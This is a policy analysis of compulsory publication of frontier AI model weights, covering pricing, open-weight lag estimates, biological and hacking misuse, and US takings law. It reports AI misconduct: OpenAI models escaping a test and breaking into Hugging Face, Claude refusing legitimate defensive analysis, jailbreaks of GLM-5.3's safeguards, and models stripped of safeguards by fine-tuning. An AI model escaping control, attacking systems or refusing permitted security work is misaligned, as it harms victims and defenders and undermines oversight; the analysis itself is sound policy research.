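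The estimate extrapolates a long way from a marketplace with just under 1% of the market. It also assumes that only price and test scores matter, though Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may care about other things, such as reliability, trust or where a model was made. Nagle also works at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. But the estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out what people gain by adapting open models or learning from them, which could be worth more than the savings.

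Most of the $24.8 billion would also be a transfer from developers to customers, so it is a poor measure of the deadweight loss. Estimating that loss requires knowing how much more people would use AI if it were cheaper. Demirer and colleagues, several of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, estimate that when one host cuts its price for a model by 1%, use of the model at that host rises by slightly more than 1%. Some of that increase presumably comes from other hosts' customers, so total use would rise by less. If a 70% price cut raised total use by half, the new use would be worth about $6 billion more than it cost to provide, or about a quarter of the $24.8 billion.

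If a closed model's weights became public, its customers would have fewer reasons not to switch providers. A customer who moves from Claude to a Chinese model has to test everything again, whereas a second host running the same Claude model should give much the same answers. But many customers buy a complete product. A programmer who uses Claude Code is also paying for the software around the model, and a bank wants a supplier it can sue.

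Usage has shifted since Nagle and Yue collected their data. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. Those models' token volume nearly tripled in those six months, but OpenRouter's total grew almost eightfold. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, and token counts don't measure revenue. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open source, finds that open models account for about a third of AI use and 4% of the revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, finds that customers keep closed models for their most valuable tasks and use open ones for low-cost work in bulk, which may explain the gap.

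Advocates of open weights cite a very different figure. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) warns that three companies handle about 88% of American businesses' use of models through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, one of the three, and so benefits if businesses think Anthropic's position is strong. It is based on a 2025 survey of enterprises, so it may be right about large companies even though developers on OpenRouter have moved away from the three.

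### American companies on Chinese models

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) investigated why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model could match them on both price and performance.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how the three companies the committees examined use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made serious use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running them. Anysphere built Composer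 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The committees report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over the previous year.

The chairmen present this as a danger and compare it with the Huawei network equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and to build an American open-weight alternative. Three companies chosen for a national security inquiry can't show how common the practice is. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model many times or serve millions of customers from a single copy. But the three companies' reasons for choosing these models are good evidence of what businesses want from open weights.

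Many uses of AI don't need a frontier model. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, told The Information that the company used OpenAI's newest models for its customer service agent but relied heavily on Qwen because there were "faster and cheaper models". Demirer and colleagues find the same pattern across the market. Programmers use models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play run mostly on much weaker ones. A published frontier model would therefore help programmers and others with hard problems most. Everyone else could still benefit indirectly, because companies could use its outputs to train small, cheap models without breaking a closed developer's terms.

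### What a download leaves out

Taboga argues that the weights are only one part of the service customers buy. A company like Anthropic also supplies the chips, connections to search engines and databases, promises about security and uptime, and software that breaks a job into steps and handles errors. The weights contain only what the model learned before training ended, so a published model lacks current prices and laws unless somebody builds a system to look them up. It also doesn't improve unless its developer publishes a new version.

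In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call open weights "inert" for anyone without the money, chips and engineers to use them. They compare them to a free library so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide. They therefore want governments to pay for running models, adapting them and collecting user feedback, as well as for training, and want public bodies to host the resulting models. They admit that Meta and other companies that publish models would also gain if taxpayers paid to run them.

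They acknowledge that private companies already host open models cheaply, but answer that a host or developer can withdraw at any time. This is convincing for future models but weaker for a model already published under a permissive licence, because if one host drops it, another can pick it up. "Inert" is also an overstatement when customers can use K3 for a dollar or two per million tokens. The argument is strongest for people whom no company finds profitable to serve. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, recommend public computing capacity and training data in local languages for the same reason. The university's rector writes in the report that no AI system has yet been formally recognised as a digital public good.

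In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the institute's director, James Landay, calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" because outsiders still can't see how developers built the model or what they trained it on. He wants developers to release the code, the tools and the training data, or at least a thorough, auditable account of the data. Without these, researchers can study the finished model but can only guess how the data shaped its cultural assumptions, and they can't test a different design at full scale.

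A law that also required developers to release their code and data would give researchers much more than the weights alone. It would also cost developers more, since rivals could use the code and data to build the next model as well as copy the last one. And some of the data isn't theirs to publish. A developer may have been allowed to train on a copyrighted book but not to distribute copies, so it is more realistic to require Landay's documented account.

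### Research, privacy, languages and continuity

Even without the training data, researchers can use weights to study a model's internal activity, test the effects of changing it, and check a developer's safety claims without its permission. They don't need their own copy of the weights to do this. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, runs open-weight models on shared machines and lets scientists examine and alter their internal workings remotely. The same arrangement could work for closed weights, but whoever controlled access, whether a developer or an agency, might turn away its critics.

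A hospital or law firm has good reason to run a model on its own computers, because confidential records never leave the building. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that local models avoid network delays and outages, with an electric car and a search and rescue drone as examples. Neither could carry eight data-centre chips, so both would need a small model. These are benefits of small open models, many of which already exist, and publishing a frontier model would add little unless someone shrank it first.

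Speakers of smaller languages gain when they can retrain a model that its developer had no commercial reason to improve in their language. Sweden's public GPT-SW3 project, which Tan and colleagues give as an example of public AI, trained its own model for Swedish and other Nordic languages. Starting from a strong model with public weights would be better than training from nothing, but retraining one the size of K3 is expensive, and its users would still need somewhere to run it.

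Having the weights matters most for keeping access to a model. After the government forced Fable 5 offline in June, The Information reported that developers were turning to open models partly because the government could hardly stop them using one. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing a model deeply integrated into one of its systems could take up to six months, so a company that lost its supplier overnight could go months without a working replacement.

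A supplier can also fail its customers by refusing particular requests. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Its staff asked Claude models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. The World Economic Forum article cites this as evidence that restricting models handicaps defenders. This is one case, and Anthropic could have fixed the problem by giving known security teams a version with looser safeguards. But Hugging Face needed help at once, and such a scheme would do little for a victim that hadn't already applied for access.

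### What could be had without publication

Restricted access or a public service could provide a good part of each of these benefits.

| Gain | How to provide it without publication | What publication would add |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | A subsidised public service, or several licensed hosts | Any company can become a host |
| Research and auditing | A secure facility or remote access to the model's internals | Researchers whom nobody would approve |
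| Confidential data | Licensed copies for large institutions | Copies for anyone who can afford to run them |
| Smaller languages | Public funding to retrain the model on the host's machines | Projects that no official or developer supports |
| Continuity | Escrow and more than one licensed host | A copy that works even if the government orders every host to stop |

For people who can't afford a good model, a subsidy can help more than publishing the weights, because it can bring the price below the cost of the chips. At $0.99 per million tokens, $1 billion a year would pay for about a thousand trillion tokens from K3, a third of OpenRouter's annual traffic at the July rate. The $1 billion is a twelfth of the buyout price in the earlier illustration. At Anthropic's prices for Fable 5, it would buy about a fifth as many tokens. But a public service would compete with private users for scarce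 chips, and a large one would raise their chip rents until manufacturers caught up with demand.

Publication is much harder to replace for users whom the state or the developer would refuse, and for uses that nobody has thought of yet. Anysphere didn't have to get its plans approved by a committee before building Composer 2 on Moonshot's model, and the public learned where the model came from only when an independent developer worked it out. A licensing agency might well have approved a coding tool, but it would have been less likely to approve a student with an odd idea or a company proposing to compete with the developer. The evidence on German chemical patents and Bell's inventions suggests that such newcomers can matter a great deal. No one has measured what they have done with open-weight models, so Özcan and colleagues had to rely on estimates for open-source software and open science.

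## How much misuse would publication add?

Publication lets criminals, as well as students with unusual ideas, use a model without anyone's approval. But criminals already have open-weight models, and some criminals get around the safeguards on hosted ones. A government deciding whether to publish a model therefore needs to know the marginal risk, which is the harm publication would add beyond what people could already do with other tools.

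*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. An analyst names a specific threat, then estimates how much risk exists without open models and how well current defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, judges how easily people could defend against that, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, hacking and biological weapons, and found that most studies had not clearly measured marginal risk.

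"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" gave automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk. That assessment was reasonable in early 2024, when security teams had used similar tools for years and language models added little. It is out of date now that models can find flaws and write working attacks by themselves.

Assessing marginal risk can also miss a gradual increase in harm. If ten open-weight releases in a row each raise total harm by 10%, the total becomes 2.6 times as high, although no single release added much. Marginal risk helps a government decide about one model, but it doesn't show whether the total is acceptable.

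### Adding up the months

The harm that publication adds depends on how much earlier people get a capability, how many of them would use it to do damage, and how well defenders have prepared by then. If an equally capable open-weight model would appear six months after a closed model's launch, publishing the closed model's weights at launch gives people the capability six months earlier. Publishing them at month four gives people the capability two months earlier, and publishing them at month six or later adds nothing.

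Let *N* be the number of people who would misuse the published model and could not do the same with other tools. Let *h* be the damage each would do in a month if nobody had prepared, and *d* the share of the remaining weak points that defenders fix each month. In the month that begins *t* months after launch, the added harm is:

*Nh*(1 − *d*)^*t*

The total is the sum of this over the months from publication until the equal open-weight model arrives. In an illustrative case, 1,000 criminals would each do $200,000 of damage a month, defenders fix 20% of the remaining weak points each month, and early access is worth $100 million a month to everyone else.

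| Publication | Months brought forward | Added harm | Added benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 6 | $738 million | $600 million | −$138 million |
| After 2 months | 4 | $378 million | $400 million | $22 million |
| After 4 months | 2 | $147 million | $200 million | $53 million |
| After 6 months | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Delaying publication reduces both its harm and its benefit, but the harm falls faster because defenders fix flaws in the meantime. If they fixed nothing, each month of early access would cause $200 million of harm, twice the benefit, and publishing at any point before month six would be a mistake.

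Some dangers shrink more slowly. A software company can repair a flaw within weeks, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. If early access added a one-in-10,000 chance each month of an epidemic that cost $10 trillion, the expected harm would be $1 billion a month, ten times the benefit. A few months' delay would barely reduce the expected harm in each remaining month.

These dollar figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The number of months is easier to measure.

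### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regularly measure the open-weight lag. They find the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open-weight model and count the months between the two releases.

The organisations use different tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's general index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a separate Epoch AI index for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from 70 short hacking tasks and from longer attacks on simulated networks.

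CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models as students and tasks as questions, and looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. The chance that a model solves a task is:

1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI used the same method two months later in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

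| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | The best at each date since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
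| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, long attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some private ones, found a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Public questions may have been in a model's training data, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle an unfamiliar task.

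The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed. But Epoch AI's list of its findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an average overall lag of about three months in October 2025, so the four-month lag that Edwards and Emberson found was a slight increase.

A model that lags by only a few months can be much less capable. CAISI's scores imply that on a task V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but Fable 5 was already well ahead of both.

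How much misuse compulsory publication would add depends mainly on how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. The past lag is a good estimate only if progress is steady, and AISI warns that its results don't predict when open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview (the first version of Mythos) made in April.

Open-weight models have not caught up with that jump as fast as the average lag would suggest. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with the best closed models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's own code, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, was stronger, but Lee and Barry's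 estimate, counted back from its release, puts it level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. If that is right, publishing Mythos Preview at launch would have made its abilities openly available more than six months sooner.

### If Chinese developers stopped publishing

All but one of the estimates in the table concern a single Chinese model. Raschka also measured Amazon's open-weight Ergo, which was 177 days behind. If Chinese releases stopped and Ergo were the best open-weight model left, the lag would grow from about three months to nearly six. A law requiring publication four months after launch would now add almost nothing, because an equal Chinese model would usually be available already. Without the Chinese releases, the law would make the same capability openly available nearly two months sooner. In the earlier illustration, that would add almost $147 million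 in harm and $200 million in benefits.

Even without a ban, Chinese developers could publish weights more slowly if Beijing tightened its draft export controls or if they became more cautious. Z.ai, for example, chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The lag could grow beyond Ergo's 177 days, since American companies also learn from Chinese models and would face less competition from them. But customers who now use Chinese models would want a replacement, which might persuade an American company to publish a better one. Older Chinese weights would remain available either way.

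Compulsory publication might also shorten the lag between closed and open-weight models. If the United States published its best closed models, developers everywhere could build on them and might release the next open-weight model sooner. Counting only the months for which the first published model was ahead would miss that effect.

### Biological weapons

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk directly before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated a determined attacker by training the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It added at most a little to the biology capabilities already available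 from other open-weight models.

OpenAI cited these results in its decision to publish. They were reassuring because gpt-oss was weaker than a closed model that the company already considered safe enough to sell without its strictest safeguards. The same comparison could not show that a frontier model is safe to publish. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had each added special protections to a leading model because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon.

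A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats and about as well on everything else. They also resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, failed far sooner.

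Filtering dangerous information out of the training data is the most promising safeguard for published weights, because it doesn't depend on users leaving the model's refusals in place. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, such as through a search tool. A frontier model may also be able to work out some of what its developer left out. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, but other researchers have since partly undone that protection.

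Filtering also has to happen before training, so a government that orders the release of an existing model gets one trained on whatever data the developer chose. A developer that knows about the rule in advance can train a filtered version for publication, but it may then have to pay for two large training runs, because drug companies and universities would still want a model that knows biology. Filtering is much harder to use against hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as repairing it.

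Two trials published in early 2026 tested how much AI helps people without expertise. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Half could use leading AI models from mid-2025 and half had only the internet. Only 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without finished the central sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

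The other trial, by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, tested people on biology questions and problems that they could solve on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. The two trials' results are compatible because knowing what to do is different from having the skill to do it in a laboratory. Both trials used models that are now more than a year old, so today's models may help more.

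Neither trial measured what publication would add. To do so, researchers would have to compare people using a hosted model with safeguards to people using the same model without them. Nearly 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' trial said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which suggests publishing those particular models would have added little. Publication would add more if developers have since improved their safeguards. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring this kind of help.

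Open-weight models seem more willing to answer sensitive questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer may hinder an attacker.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts for some 30 governments, treats the biological risk as serious but the evidence as uncertain. It says developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, which is a weaker claim than saying the models do help. It also says the leading open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones and have safeguards that are easier to remove. A government that accepts this assessment has good reason to test a model carefully before publishing it, but the report doesn't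 establish that publishing today's frontier models would cause an attack.

### Hacking

The evidence on hacking is much stronger, because researchers can safely test complete attacks on simulated networks. One of these simulations, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI and CAISI found that K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best closed models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most capable finished six and seven times out of ten.

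The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack a small, poorly defended network once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no staff watching for intruders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the target that its designers had built in.

K3's safeguards did not interfere with these tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but its safeguards did not stop it from working on an attack against known flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In any case, an estimate of marginal risk should assume that people who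 download a model to misuse it will remove its safeguards.

Price affects how many people can use a model to attack others. According to AISI, a full-length attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far as the others, but a criminal can afford many attempts at that price.

Most criminals could not afford the hardware to run a large open-weight model such as K3. They would have to rent it or use a hosting company, which might notice what they were doing. This obstacle shrinks with time. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

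*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2026) examines the period between the publication of a fix for the Firefox browser and its arrival on users' computers. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public, turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once.

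### Misuse so far

Criminals have shown interest in open-weight models. A security consultant told Axios that soon after GLM-5.2's release in June, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easy it was to get round its safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Forum talk is weak evidence of actual attacks. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) wrote in September that attackers were using AI to write better phishing messages, copy websites and run parts of their operations. But Sanabria saw little sign that they often used it to find flaws unknown to the software's makers, and old flaws that companies had failed to fix were still enough for them.

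A wave of newly disclosed security flaws in October, which some people called "Black October", led Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long supported open models, to reconsider their cyber risks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats the wave as the moment when AI's risks to computer security began to materialise, although the strain on security staff also looked like "the system working".

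The best-known flaws of that month are poor evidence against open weights. They were in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and security researchers found them with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Attackers soon tried to exploit them, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass attacks by 26 October.

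Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a clearer account on 24 November. It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

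The rise in attacks began within weeks of the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, which suggests a link, but the agency's account does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access. Even if it did, some of the attackers who used GLM-5.3 would have managed with K3 or GLM-5.2, so only the extra damage would count as GLM-5.3's marginal risk. The account does show that a black market in model access already exists, so keeping weights secret will not keep a model away from every criminal.

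Closed models have been involved in several of the most serious incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to do most of the work of spying on about 30 organisations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as the first large-scale spying campaign that AI carried out almost entirely by itself. The consultancy, which sells security services, also cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's escaped models found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had never published those models' weights, and it lost control of them without any outsider misusing them.

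Counting incidents does not show that closed models are more dangerous. Anthropic discovered the spying campaign because it could see how its customers were using Claude, and it then closed the group's accounts. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Anthropic could not have seen the activity, and the public might never have heard about it. Closed models were also the most capable ones at the time, so skilled attackers had good reason to prefer them. These incidents are better evidence that hosted safeguards sometimes fail than that publication would add no risk.

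### What defenders gain

Attackers and defenders need many of the same abilities, so publication could also make people safer. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says GLM-5.3 could help companies find their own flaws at lower cost. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code. A small software project can run such scans without applying to an American company for access.

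Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has since also argued that open weights help defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

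The Firefox results support Papadatos's argument. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software company has written a fix and users have installed it, and the fix can show attackers where to look. An attacker also needs only one unpatched flaw. Cheaper scanning helps well-run companies keep up, but owners of old equipment that nobody maintains may face the attacks without getting any fixes.

Much of the defensive benefit is also possible without publication. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, using restricted access to Mythos Preview, fixed 423 security flaws in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's restricted programme found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Defenders in the programme had access more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights became public.

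By comparison, Z.ai's chosen partners had two weeks of early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their strongest hacking models. Two weeks is long enough to find many software flaws, but not to install most of the fixes on people's computers.

Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare in June that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That was premature, since a month later K3 was still far behind the leading closed models. Uren's argument does apply to older closed models, including Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 matched on AISI's short tasks. Publishing Opus 4.6 now would add little to the hacking risk, and defenders could use it for free.

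The defensive case for publishing a closed model's weights is therefore strongest when open models have already caught up with it. If the model is still well ahead, defenders gain more from getting it before attackers do. Restricted access can give them that head start, provided it reaches small software projects and hospitals as well as the largest technology companies.

### Capabilities that would change the answer

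A government should compare a closed model with the best open-weight model one ability at a time, because the closed model could be no better on average but far better at hacking. If tests found no dangerous ability in which the closed model was clearly ahead, publishing it would add little misuse, even if it was ahead in translation or ordinary office work.

Publication should wait if a model can reliably break into well-defended networks and no open-weight model can. Tests of this ability would need active defenders, which AISI's current simulations lack. The length of the delay should depend on how quickly users install fixes for the flaws the model finds. A fixed delay of four months would be too short if most users had not installed the fixes by then.

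In biology, a trial in which models without safeguards clearly helped novices complete the laboratory work would be enough to rule out publication until an equally capable open-weight model existed. Good evidence that a model could help trained scientists make a known disease more dangerous would also be enough. A filtered version might still be publishable if it did not provide this help even after serious attempts to restore the missing knowledge. If an equally capable open-weight model had already appeared, withholding the closed one would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on vaccines, disease monitoring and checks on orders for dangerous DNA.

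The risk would also rise if models could act with less human direction. The earlier calculation assumes that the number of criminals limits the damage. If one person could use thousands of copies of a model to choose targets, break in and pay for more computing power with the proceeds, a few more criminals could do enormous harm. Published copies might also keep attacking after their user lost control of them, and no developer could switch them off.

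Nothing appears to require American officials to make any of these comparisons before an open-weight release. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework covers certain closed frontier models but, so far, no open ones. A law that compelled publication would need its own tests, and somebody with the power to stop the release of any model that failed them.

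## What the law allows and what it would cost

If the US government ordered a developer to publish the weights of its best model, the developer would almost certainly sue. American courts have apparently never decided such a case, so lawyers reason from older disputes, mainly over pesticide data and cigarette ingredients.

### How American law classes weights

Federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. The weights of a closed model meet both conditions. Copyright probably doesn't protect them, and patents cover only some training methods. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) points out that patents don't cover abstract ideas such as a new algorithm. Most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and know-how that nobody could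 define in a patent application. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, AI companies now often sue competitors and former employees over secrets partly because they have little other protection.

Trade secret law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but anyone may discover the secret independently, and protection ends once the secret is public. A patent owner, by contrast, can still sue copiers after the patent is published. If the government published a developer's weights, the developer could no longer enforce trade secret rights in them against anyone.

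A confidential licence need not end trade secret protection, because a secret remains protected when its owner shares it only with people who have a duty to keep it. If ten licensees each held a copy of the weights, the developer could still sue an eleventh company that stole one, and it would still have a product to sell.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the clause. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety studies of its pesticides, and it objected when the Environmental Protection Agency used such studies to assess competitors' products and prepared to disclose some of them. Musser notes that an appeals court ruled in 2006 that patent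 owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents, so patents may not be property under the clause. Secret weights may therefore have stronger constitutional protection than a patented invention.

Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended on when the company submitted each study. From 1972 to 1978 the pesticide law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so Monsanto had reason to expect secrecy, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the law set out in advance how the agency would use companies' data, so a company that still chose to apply could not claim that this use was a taking.

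Courts automatically treat a rule as a taking if it removes all economically beneficial use of the property. Otherwise they weigh how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. One judge in the majority thought that publishing a trade secret destroys the property completely, while the other reached the same result by applying the three-part test. In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) knows of no successful claim that disclosing a trade secret is automatically a taking. Hattingh adds that the older takings rules fit such cases awkwardly because publication extinguishes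 the property without transferring it to anyone.

The outcome for weights would depend heavily on what the court counted as the property. Publication destroys the secret entirely, but the developer can still run the model and charge for access. In the earlier example of a model that costs $5 billion, publication at launch reduced earnings from $9.6 billion to $2.4 billion, a loss of 75%. In 1926, the Supreme Court upheld a zoning rule that allegedly cut the value of a company's land by about the same percentage. Unlike that rule, which didn't let strangers build on the land, publication gives competitors the developer's main asset. An order to publish existing models without compensation would probably fail.

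A law that applied only to models trained after it passed would be easier to defend, because developers would know the terms before investing. Musser reports that scholars disagree about how much difference this makes. Some think a company has no claim if the government never promised secrecy. Others reply that the government can't make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to do business.

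The Supreme Court partly took the second view in 2015, in a case about an Agriculture Department requirement that raisin growers hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court said that selling raisins was not a special benefit the government could withhold, unlike permission to sell dangerous pesticides. By that reasoning, the government would have a stronger case for imposing conditions on the sale of a model that can break into computer networks, which is dangerous as a pesticide is, than on one that translates letters. Its legal argument would therefore be strongest for the most dangerous models, which it has the least reason to publish.

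Giving developers advance notice that they must publish their model weights reduces the compensation the government owes, but it also makes publication a standing rule, which discourages investment. A surprise one-off order would do less harm to future training but would cost the government the most.

Musser lists exceptions that let the government act without paying, including emergencies and, to some extent, the protection of public health. These exceptions could support an order to give regulators a model for safety testing, but they are a poor basis for an order to publish it, because publication may increase the danger.

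### Public use and the price

The public use requirement would hardly restrict the government. In *Monsanto*, the Court accepted that making it easier for competitors to enter the pesticide market was a public purpose. A law meant to lower AI prices or encourage follow-on innovation would very likely qualify.

Just compensation normally means the market value of what the owner loses, regardless of what the public gains. A compulsory purchase therefore wouldn't need the markup in Kremer's auction. If a model's private value is $6 billion, a court might award about that, while a voluntary buyout with a markup of 2 would cost $12 billion. The developer could ask for more by arguing that publication had also damaged the rest of its business. When the government takes part of a farm, it usually has to pay for any fall in the value of the remainder. A developer could similarly claim for lost sales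 of its next model if customers had moved to another company.

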